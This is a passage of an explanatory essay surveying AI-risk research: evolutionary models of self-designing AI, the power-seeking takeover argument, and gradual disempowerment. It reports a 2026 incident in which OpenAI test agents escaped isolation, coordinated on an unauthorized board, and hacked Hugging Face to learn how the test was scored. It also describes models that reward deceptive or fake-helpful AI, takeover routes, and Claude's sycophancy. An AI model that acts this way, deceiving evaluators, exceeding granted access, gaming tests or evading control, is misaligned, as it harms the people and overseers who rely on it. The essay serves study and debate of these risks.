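In ordinary evolution, mutations are small and random. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead models AI programs that design their successors, which may look nothing like them, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching family tree. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

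Harris first shows that fitness need not increase, because a program that people favour may design worse successors. To rule this out, he assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which can only make more copies of itself. Good designs then never disappear. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average fitness of the population approaches the highest value that any reachable program has.

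Harris then supposes that evaluators reward two things without being able to separate them:

fitness = contribution from ability + contribution from deception

If a program can earn up to 10 units of computing power through ability and up to 3 through deception, only a program that earns the maximum from both reaches the highest possible fitness, 13. The population therefore ends up as able and as deceptive as it can be. Before then, a program that earns 8 through ability and 3 through deception beats an honest one that earns 10. A type with fitness 13 that starts as 1% of a population with fitness 10 makes up more than half of it after 18 generations.

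People control all the copying in this model, so the AI is domesticated, but it still becomes deceptive. The programs design their successors deliberately, so the deception doesn't come from blind variation. This fits Boudry and Friederich's view that the selection criteria matter more than the source of variation, but it undermines the comfort they draw from that view, because people who control reproduction can still reward the wrong thing by mistake.

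The result depends on deception raising a program's fitness. If evaluators catch deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, deception lowers fitness and the fittest program is honest. Harris's model leaves out any such response. It also assumes that deception doesn't reduce ability and that programs don't communicate. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, but he notes that programs could still learn to cheat on the tests.

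### Lo and Zhao's model of dependence

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need them. Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, ask when natural selection would favor such kindness. In their model, each copy of an AI can put all its resources into making more copies, or use a share of them, c, to help people. Helping humanity as a whole gives a lineage no advantage, because rival lineages benefit just as much from a prosperous humanity. Selection favors helping only if the lineage that helps gets some reward that its rivals don't.

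In each generation, there is a probability p that a hardware failure or other shock hits every copy in the lineage at once, and people then choose which copies to restore. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times but makes it more likely to be restored after a shock. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out if people restore only helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself.

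The lineage that grows fastest in the long run devotes this share of its actions to helping:

share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + R) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here s is people's accuracy, meaning the chance that they restore a helpful copy and also the chance that they refuse a selfish one. It has to be above one half. R is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. A negative result means no helping at all, and a result above 1 means that every action helps. With a shock in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, the formula gives:

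| People's accuracy | AI can't restore itself (R = 0) | R = 0.1 | R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So Butler's reasoning works only within narrow limits. Even an AI that depends completely on people has no incentive to help them if people judge it correctly only 85% of the time. Once it can do about a fifth of its own repairs, even perfect judgement by people makes little difference. Dependence can also fade without new technology, because a growing AI population shares a limited amount of human help, so each copy's own ability to recover matters relatively more.

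People may not survive even if AI is sometimes helpful. Suppose a selfish action harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them, and AI becomes so influential that people's own growth rate hardly matters. About half of AI's actions would then have to be helpful for people to survive, far more than the 20% at the top of the table. Below the halfway mark, the human population in the model shrinks to nothing if AI can keep outgrowing people without their help. If AI depends on people entirely, it collapses as their numbers fall, and they then recover.

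In Lo and Zhao's model, luck can decide whether people survive. They ran one version 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the shocks, and people survived in 52% of the runs. Early shocks helped people by slowing AI's growth while the human population, and with it people's capacity to reward helpful AI, was still rising.

Punishing selfish AI is more complicated than discarding 15% of its copies. In another example, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one honest or openly selfish copy in ten. If copies judged selfish lose 30% of their offspring, the honest helpers do best. If they lose 90%, the fakers do best, with a relative fitness of 0.85 against 0.819 for the honest helpers. Fakers always escape punishment, but honest copies are sometimes punished by mistake, so harsher punishment shifts the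 advantage toward fakers.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the shock rate, how much growth an AI loses by helping, or AI's effect on human numbers. Their model also treats people crudely, making population growth depend directly on how much AI helps or harms, with no governments or companies in between. It is more useful for finding what would change the result. The most important factor it identifies is whether people reward helpful AI in normal times, and not only after disasters. If they do, selection can favour AI that always helps, even if it no longer needs people to restore it. The extra reward that helpful copies get only has to make up for the growth they lose by helping. If people identify helpful AI with 95% accuracy and helping reduces growth by 10%, a reward worth about 11% of an AI's normal growth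 is enough.

Checking accurately what an AI does takes time and money, but people who never check also benefit when AI behaves better. If everyone shares those benefits equally, the people who check do worse than those who don't, and in the model they gradually disappear. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Below that number, AI has little reason to help, so people have even less reason to check.

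## Takeover: AI systems that seize control

Selection could make AI that harms people widespread even if no system were trying to gain power over them. In a takeover, AI systems themselves seize control from people. Risk analysts more often write about loss of control, which means that people no longer have control, whatever the cause.

More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The definition doesn't mention motive. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet far more often than he had intended, slowing or stopping thousands of computers.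 The program had no aim of gaining power, and administrators soon got rid of it, so this was a brief loss of control in the everyday sense, without a takeover. But an attempted takeover that fails may leave people fully in control.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as a matter of degree. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and people have few ways to contain the harm.

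Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, uses "takeover" more broadly. In his November 2026 lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Read literally, this includes a world where people willingly gave AI control and can't take it back, although his lectures are mostly about AI that fights for control.

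### The power-seeking argument

The usual argument that AI might attempt a takeover makes four claims:

1. Some AI systems will have goals.
2. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want.
3. Power helps with most goals, so these systems will seek it.
4. A sufficiently able system could win power over people.

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

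| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

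The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year. Doubling the probability that alignment is this difficult, from 40% to 80%, would alone raise the product to about 10%.

### Where unwanted goals could come from

For this argument, a system has a goal if it picks the actions it expects to bring about some result. The system need not be conscious, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The chess engine Stockfish presumably feels nothing, but it defends its king against attack. It isn't obvious that very capable AI must have goals, but people deliberately build goal-directed agents because these can replace paid labour.

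Training can produce unwanted goals in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. A system may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to seek the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

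Thorstad objects that these systems were too simple to understand what people meant. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such understanding is enough, because an AI could recognise the right values without acting on them. A model's answer in a short chat is also weak evidence of how an agent will act when it is stuck on a long task.

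### What the theorems mean by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim that power helps with most goals. He imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events to one of several outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a value and always takes the path with the highest expected value. Since we don't know what the agent values, Tarsney treats the values as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes.

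Suppose one door lets the agent choose among outcomes A, B and C, and another lets it choose only between A and B. One time in three, the agent prefers C and takes the first door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it picks at random. It therefore takes the first door 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of the time.

Some kinds of power appeal to every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose one position gives the agent a 60% chance of whichever outcome it picks, and another gives it 90%, with the other outcomes sharing the remainder equally. Any such agent would choose the second position, and it might even take a risk to get there. If it values one outcome at 1 and all others at 0, it would accept almost a one-in-three risk of failing and having no chance of that outcome, because 2/3 × 90% = 60%.

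Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which ones such agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, and the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because in the second that outcome would still have a one-in-twelve chance of happening. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%.

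This problem largely disappears when an agent can get nearly absolute power, because such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Tarsney therefore thinks the claim is most informative about AI that has a good chance of near-total power, and much less informative about AI in a world like today's, where many parties compete and seeking power is risky.

Power in Tarsney's sense is close to what Bales calls power-to, so it doesn't have to be power over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. Tarsney leaves open when an AI seeking power would have to take it from others.

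### Useful power and catastrophic power

Thorstad examines an earlier theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, a definition that matches none of the three forms of disempowerment Bales distinguishes. Their theorem implies that keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown, is better for most possible goals. To see why in a simplified case, suppose an agent can shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any of five other states. If the values of the six states are random, shutdown is best only one time in six.

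Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network has 95 states, then by the same kind of count, 95% of agents would enter Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. A clever agent would presumably see that the 95 states are much alike and wouldn't value them separately. But if so, counting states isn't a good way to predict whether it will avoid shutdown either.

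The broader problem is that trained systems don't get their values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, but a decent person doesn't become more likely to commit a crime just because we can list more of them.

An agent that finds power useful may still not pursue it, or may want only a little. Thorstad says he likes being paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for AI takeover works only if AI systems would pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds no good argument that a wide range of AI systems would do this.

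Thorstad's criticism of the theorems seems right, and Tarsney himself says he hasn't shown that real AI systems would have anything like random goals. But neither point shows that AI will have the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. That depends on which behavior training rewards, and selection for selfishness could weaken such scruples over time.

### How large an advantage AI would need

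An AI that sought power over people would start with very little, because people own the chips it runs on, control the bank accounts, and command the police and armies.

Some sceptics argue that people would have many chances to stop a takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. On this view, a takeover could happen only if people built the AI, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, gave it access to terrible weapons and then failed to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

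Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed. It could make money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into systems and keep copies of itself in many places. Like Bostrom, they also think people might depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Rendall and colleagues add that it could offer its code to foreign governments by promising them world domination. They also warn that people and AI might each fear that the other would strike first, giving both a reason to attack even if they preferred to cooperate.

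These replies assume a superintelligence, so they make it plausible that a large enough advantage would overcome people's control of hardware, money and law, but they don't show how large the advantage would have to be.

The risk of a takeover depends partly on how well people detect failed attempts. Suppose a takeover has five independent steps, such as getting money, computers and human helpers, and an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. An attempt would then succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). An AI with a 90% chance at each step would succeed about 59% of the time. But if the weaker AI could make 100 independent attempts without anyone noticing the failures, it would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If people noticed the first failure and stopped the AI for good, its chance would remain about 3%.

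Swoboda and colleagues think the decision about whether to build a superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint. To use it, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. This may be hard, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks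 that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The Hugging Face hack is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers don't want. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most continued. One avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", yet kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The moral reasons GPT-4o gave in Thorstad's chat are weak reassurance, because some of these agents also recognised that their actions were wrong and continued anyway.

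The break-in also supports a modest version of the claim that power helps with most goals. The agents gained access to computers and cooperated with one another because this might help them get a passing score. But this doesn't show that they wanted control over people. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that the incident developed almost as a takeover attempt would. It mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. Proponents of the power-seeking argument most need to show that AI systems would have that ambition.

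The 700 agents that attacked a company were 58% of a group of 1,200, but at most 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many agents are willing to attack a company, because most of the others never found the message board and we don't know how many of them would have refused to join.

The investigation also had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not examine how the agents under investigation later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

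### Forecasts

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the odds would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expected them to be more careful, but still considered the risk exceptionally high. He admitted that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supported any particular number.

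One reason for his alarm is the surge of mathematical results in October. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning made similar progress. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises a podcast whose host said Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, whether or not it would try to.

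Hinton found Christiano's warning terrifying, especially the suggestion that a takeover could happen within 18 months, and said he would pass it on to government leaders. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports this reaction and earlier estimates by both men. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes a newer estimate that Hinton gave the BBC in September. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports Christiano's warning alongside the views of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic.

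| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | Not specified | About 50% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
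| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Marcus | Human extinction | Near term | No credible scenario |

These estimates concern different events, and a takeover need not kill everyone, so the difference between Christiano's two figures doesn't show that he changed his mind. But Hinton seems more worried than before. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a 10% risk over ten years would become 1 − 0.9³ = 27% over thirty, which is above his earlier range.

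According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton also compares the July break-in to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He expects AI's "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems, though he does not consider himself a doomer.

Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and the threat of biological weapons. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more skeptical. In 2024 she called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The break-in makes it harder to rely on an AI's values in this way, though the agents were not superintelligent.

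LeCun relies more on defences. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning on a podcast with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug.

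Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. The break-in gives each of them some support. People recovered from it, as LeCun would expect, but none of the 1,200 agents warned anyone, which is a bad sign for his plan to use AI to guard against AI. However, nobody had assigned those agents to be guards, whereas LeCun's assistants would have that job.

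### Fast and slow loss of control

People could lose control to AI suddenly, through a takeover, or gradually. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how a machine with a badly chosen objective could prevent people from switching it off. He also describes a slower route, in which people let machines run their civilisation until later generations no longer learn how to run it themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a gradual loss of control is more likely than a sudden one. Developers can look for warning signs of a takeover by testing whether an AI deceives them or resists shutdown. But people could gradually lose control even if every AI passed those tests, because each one might do exactly what people asked.

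## Losing influence gradually, without a takeover

Russell's slower route, in which people leave machines to run their civilisation, raises the question of why nobody would turn back. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues gave the most detailed answer. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without a takeover as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

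### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states mostly provide what people want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, attention and consent, so they have to keep people alive and fairly cooperative whatever their leaders intend. Even brutal regimes have needed soldiers who would obey and farmers with enough to eat. Nobody has seen how a state or an economy behaves without this need, which makes it easy to overlook. The argument then goes roughly like this:

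1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less leverage over them.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, AI will supply those things more effectively.
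5. Losses of influence in one institution will spread to others.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and they may never recover their influence.

People could gradually lose influence over the economy by losing their wages. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because the customer has money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI did the work, wages would disappear and companies would produce for whoever had the money instead.

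Companies whose managers check every decision may lose to rivals that let AI decide, as in Hendrycks's argument about selection. Companies that employ people also have to follow rules on pay and safety that don't apply to software. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. If students think AI will soon do the accounting, few will train as accountants, and companies will have to use AI because they can't find enough accountants.

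Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited how harmful they can become, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

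States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wanted educated workers and a willing army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might not do. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

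Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing institution can influence the healthy ones that might correct it. Governments can regulate companies, for instance, but companies can also influence governments. Their example is tobacco companies, which spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they now rely on the state without the state relying on them.

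### Richer, with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss relative if people's influence shrinks compared with AI's, even if their lives improve. The loss becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer but direct a shrinking share of spending | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
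| Culture | Human art thrives on the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | People can't understand the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI drafts the laws and advises the politicians | The state treats people as a nuisance to be managed |

Suppose people receive half of all income, counting wages, dividends and benefits. AI-run companies keep the other half and reinvest it. People's income grows by 2% a year, while the economy grows by 10%.

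| Year | People's income | Total income | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 61 | 259 | 23.5% |
| 20 | 74 | 673 | 11.0% |
| 30 | 91 | 1,745 | 5.2% |

After 30 years people are 81% richer (1.02³⁰ = 1.81), but the economy is more than 17 times as large, and people's share of it has halved about every nine years. Anyone who looked only at living standards would see improvement and miss this decline.

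How much that share would buy depends on the product. People could afford more phones and medicines than before, because factories can make more of them, but the supply of land can't grow much. If land prices rose in line with total income, people could buy only about a tenth as much land as at the start, even with their larger income (1.81 ÷ 17.4). They wouldn't necessarily go hungry, since farmers with better methods might grow the same food on a tenth of the land, and people who already own their homes wouldn't have to buy them again. But a shrinking share of total income could still leave people able to buy less of some things than before, even while their incomes rose.

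The share matters more directly wherever people and AI-run companies bid against each other for influence. If each side spends 1% of its income on lobbying, their spending starts out equal, but after 30 years the companies spend 18 times as much as people do.

### Ownership and votes

People can get income from what they own, not only from wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) observes that artificial labour does a worker's tasks, but people can accumulate and own it as they do machinery. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the savings therefore go first to its owners. If everyone owned enough shares, people could stop working and still receive most of the economy's income.

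But the owners would have to save to keep their share. Suppose people own half of all capital, AI-run companies own the other half, and all of it earns 10% a year. The companies reinvest everything. If people spend four-fifths of their returns, their wealth grows by 2% a year, and after 30 years they own about 9% of the total. If they spend only a tenth, they still own 43%. A billionaire can easily live on a tenth of their returns, but a retired nurse with modest savings can't. Ownership might therefore keep some people influential for a long time without doing much for the rest.

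*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that if AI systems own capital themselves, the human-owned share will shrink towards zero as the AI economy outgrows the human one, even if the AI systems respect human property rights. Lawmakers could refuse to let AI own property, but such a ban would be less useful if people legally owned the companies while AI made all the decisions.

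Rapid growth can also leave existing owners behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept much of their land, but most new wealth no longer came from land.

Economic growth can reduce people's share of income without reducing their share of votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the income example, people have 5% of the income after 30 years but still cast every vote. A 10% tax on the rest of the economy would raise 165, almost twice what people earn, so they would have a strong motive and the legal power to impose it.

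The difficulty is making AI-run companies pay. The earlier test of refusal depends on whether a vote against the companies actually stops them. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-funded governments to rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remained one, but it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work. Retired people also have plenty of political influence without working, though they vote in the same elections as working relatives who share their interests. These cases give some hope but don't settle the question, because no electorate has yet had to hold on to power in a state that needed nobody's labour.

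### Whether people would fight back

Kulveit and colleagues say little about people who resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, as "insufficiently sociologically specified". He objects that, although they describe causes, every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse, as if people would watch their own decline without organising against it.

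Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds under American, European and Chinese institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

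He proposes that a "social singularity" could come before any technological one. He means a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, widespread fear of losing control to AI could lead people to restrict it so heavily that they never lose control.

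A simple calculation shows why the missing feedback matters. Suppose that each year people hand over to AI 10% of the decisions they still make. After 30 years they make only about 4% of the decisions they started with. If each year they also take back 5% of the decisions they have handed over, their share settles at one third, because 10% of one third equals 5% of two thirds. If they take back only 1% a year, it settles at about 9%.

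Kulveit and colleagues can be read as predicting that people will take back influence from AI at a falling rate. People lose the skills they would need, AI-assisted police can stop protests before they grow, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind its rivals. People also have to notice the problem before they can resist it. Benjamin Boudreaux, who modelled the loss of human agency with the mathematician Alvin Moon, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when AI takes over.

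*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) partly answers the complaint about missing detail. It models how a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes over time, and so specifies the dynamics of the central loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But the model has only one person and one adviser, so it leaves out the unions, elections and riots that Jedlička most wants to include.

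Jedlička is right that resistance makes steady decline less likely, but it is harder to say whether resistance would succeed. The Luddites delayed the machines only briefly, and he grants that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and by then it might be too late.

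### Whether people can keep control while AI does the work

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more optimistic case in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but deny that this must make it more powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can withhold it from a very capable system by limiting what the system can access.

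They think the usual picture of control is too narrow. If a person has to approve every action, that person either becomes a rubber stamp or slows the company so much that a less careful rival wins. But there are many lighter methods:

- **Auditing** checks a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- **Monitoring** alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- **Circuit breakers** stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
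- **Least privilege** gives it access only to what its task requires.
- **Reversible actions** let people undo its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control, along with specifying what AI should do. Factory work has already changed in this way, from making things by hand to supervising the machines that make them. If their prediction is right, institutions would still need people, which would undermine the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Narayanan and Kapoor also propose using simpler AI systems to oversee more capable ones. This weakens their prediction, because the better such oversight works, the fewer human supervisors a company needs.

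"AI as Normal Technology" argues that market forces will do the most to keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Its main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These cases are good evidence that visible accidents hurt the companies responsible, but gradual disempowerment need not involve any accidents. The market would not penalize a company whose AI served its customers flawlessly, even if it had no human staff and humans made none of its decisions.

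Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people can supervise AI that works too fast and on too large a scale for them to follow. Both sides agree that checking every decision is uncompetitive, so they disagree mainly about whether the lighter methods are good enough. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened even though OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, which shows how these methods can fail. But other controls may have prevented many failures that nobody heard about.

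Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they say requires a deeper analysis. This is a large gap in any reply to gradual disempowerment, because soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the strongest reasons for a state to listen to its people. Even if commercial regulation worked as they hope, governments could still automate their armies.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

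Nobody has measured how much influence humanity has lost to AI, but there is evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

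A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe case might be Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user handing most of their decisions to Claude.

| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
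|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user regretted acting on Claude's advice or wording | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations studied, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

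Claude most often contributed by agreeing too readily with beliefs that users already had, and it seldom invented the distortions itself. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, which is worrying because developers use such ratings in training. The share of these conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, and the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

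The true rates could be higher or lower. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so, which would make the last two kinds of harm more common than the table shows. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The study covers only single conversations with one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company.

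Even perfect measurements of this kind would provide little evidence about gradual disempowerment, because a person whose beliefs are accurate and whose actions match their values counts as empowered in this study, even if they have no job and no say in how their country is run. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a possible connection between the two kinds of disempowerment. Before AI agents replace people, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams rely on AI for their judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

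### The falling labour share

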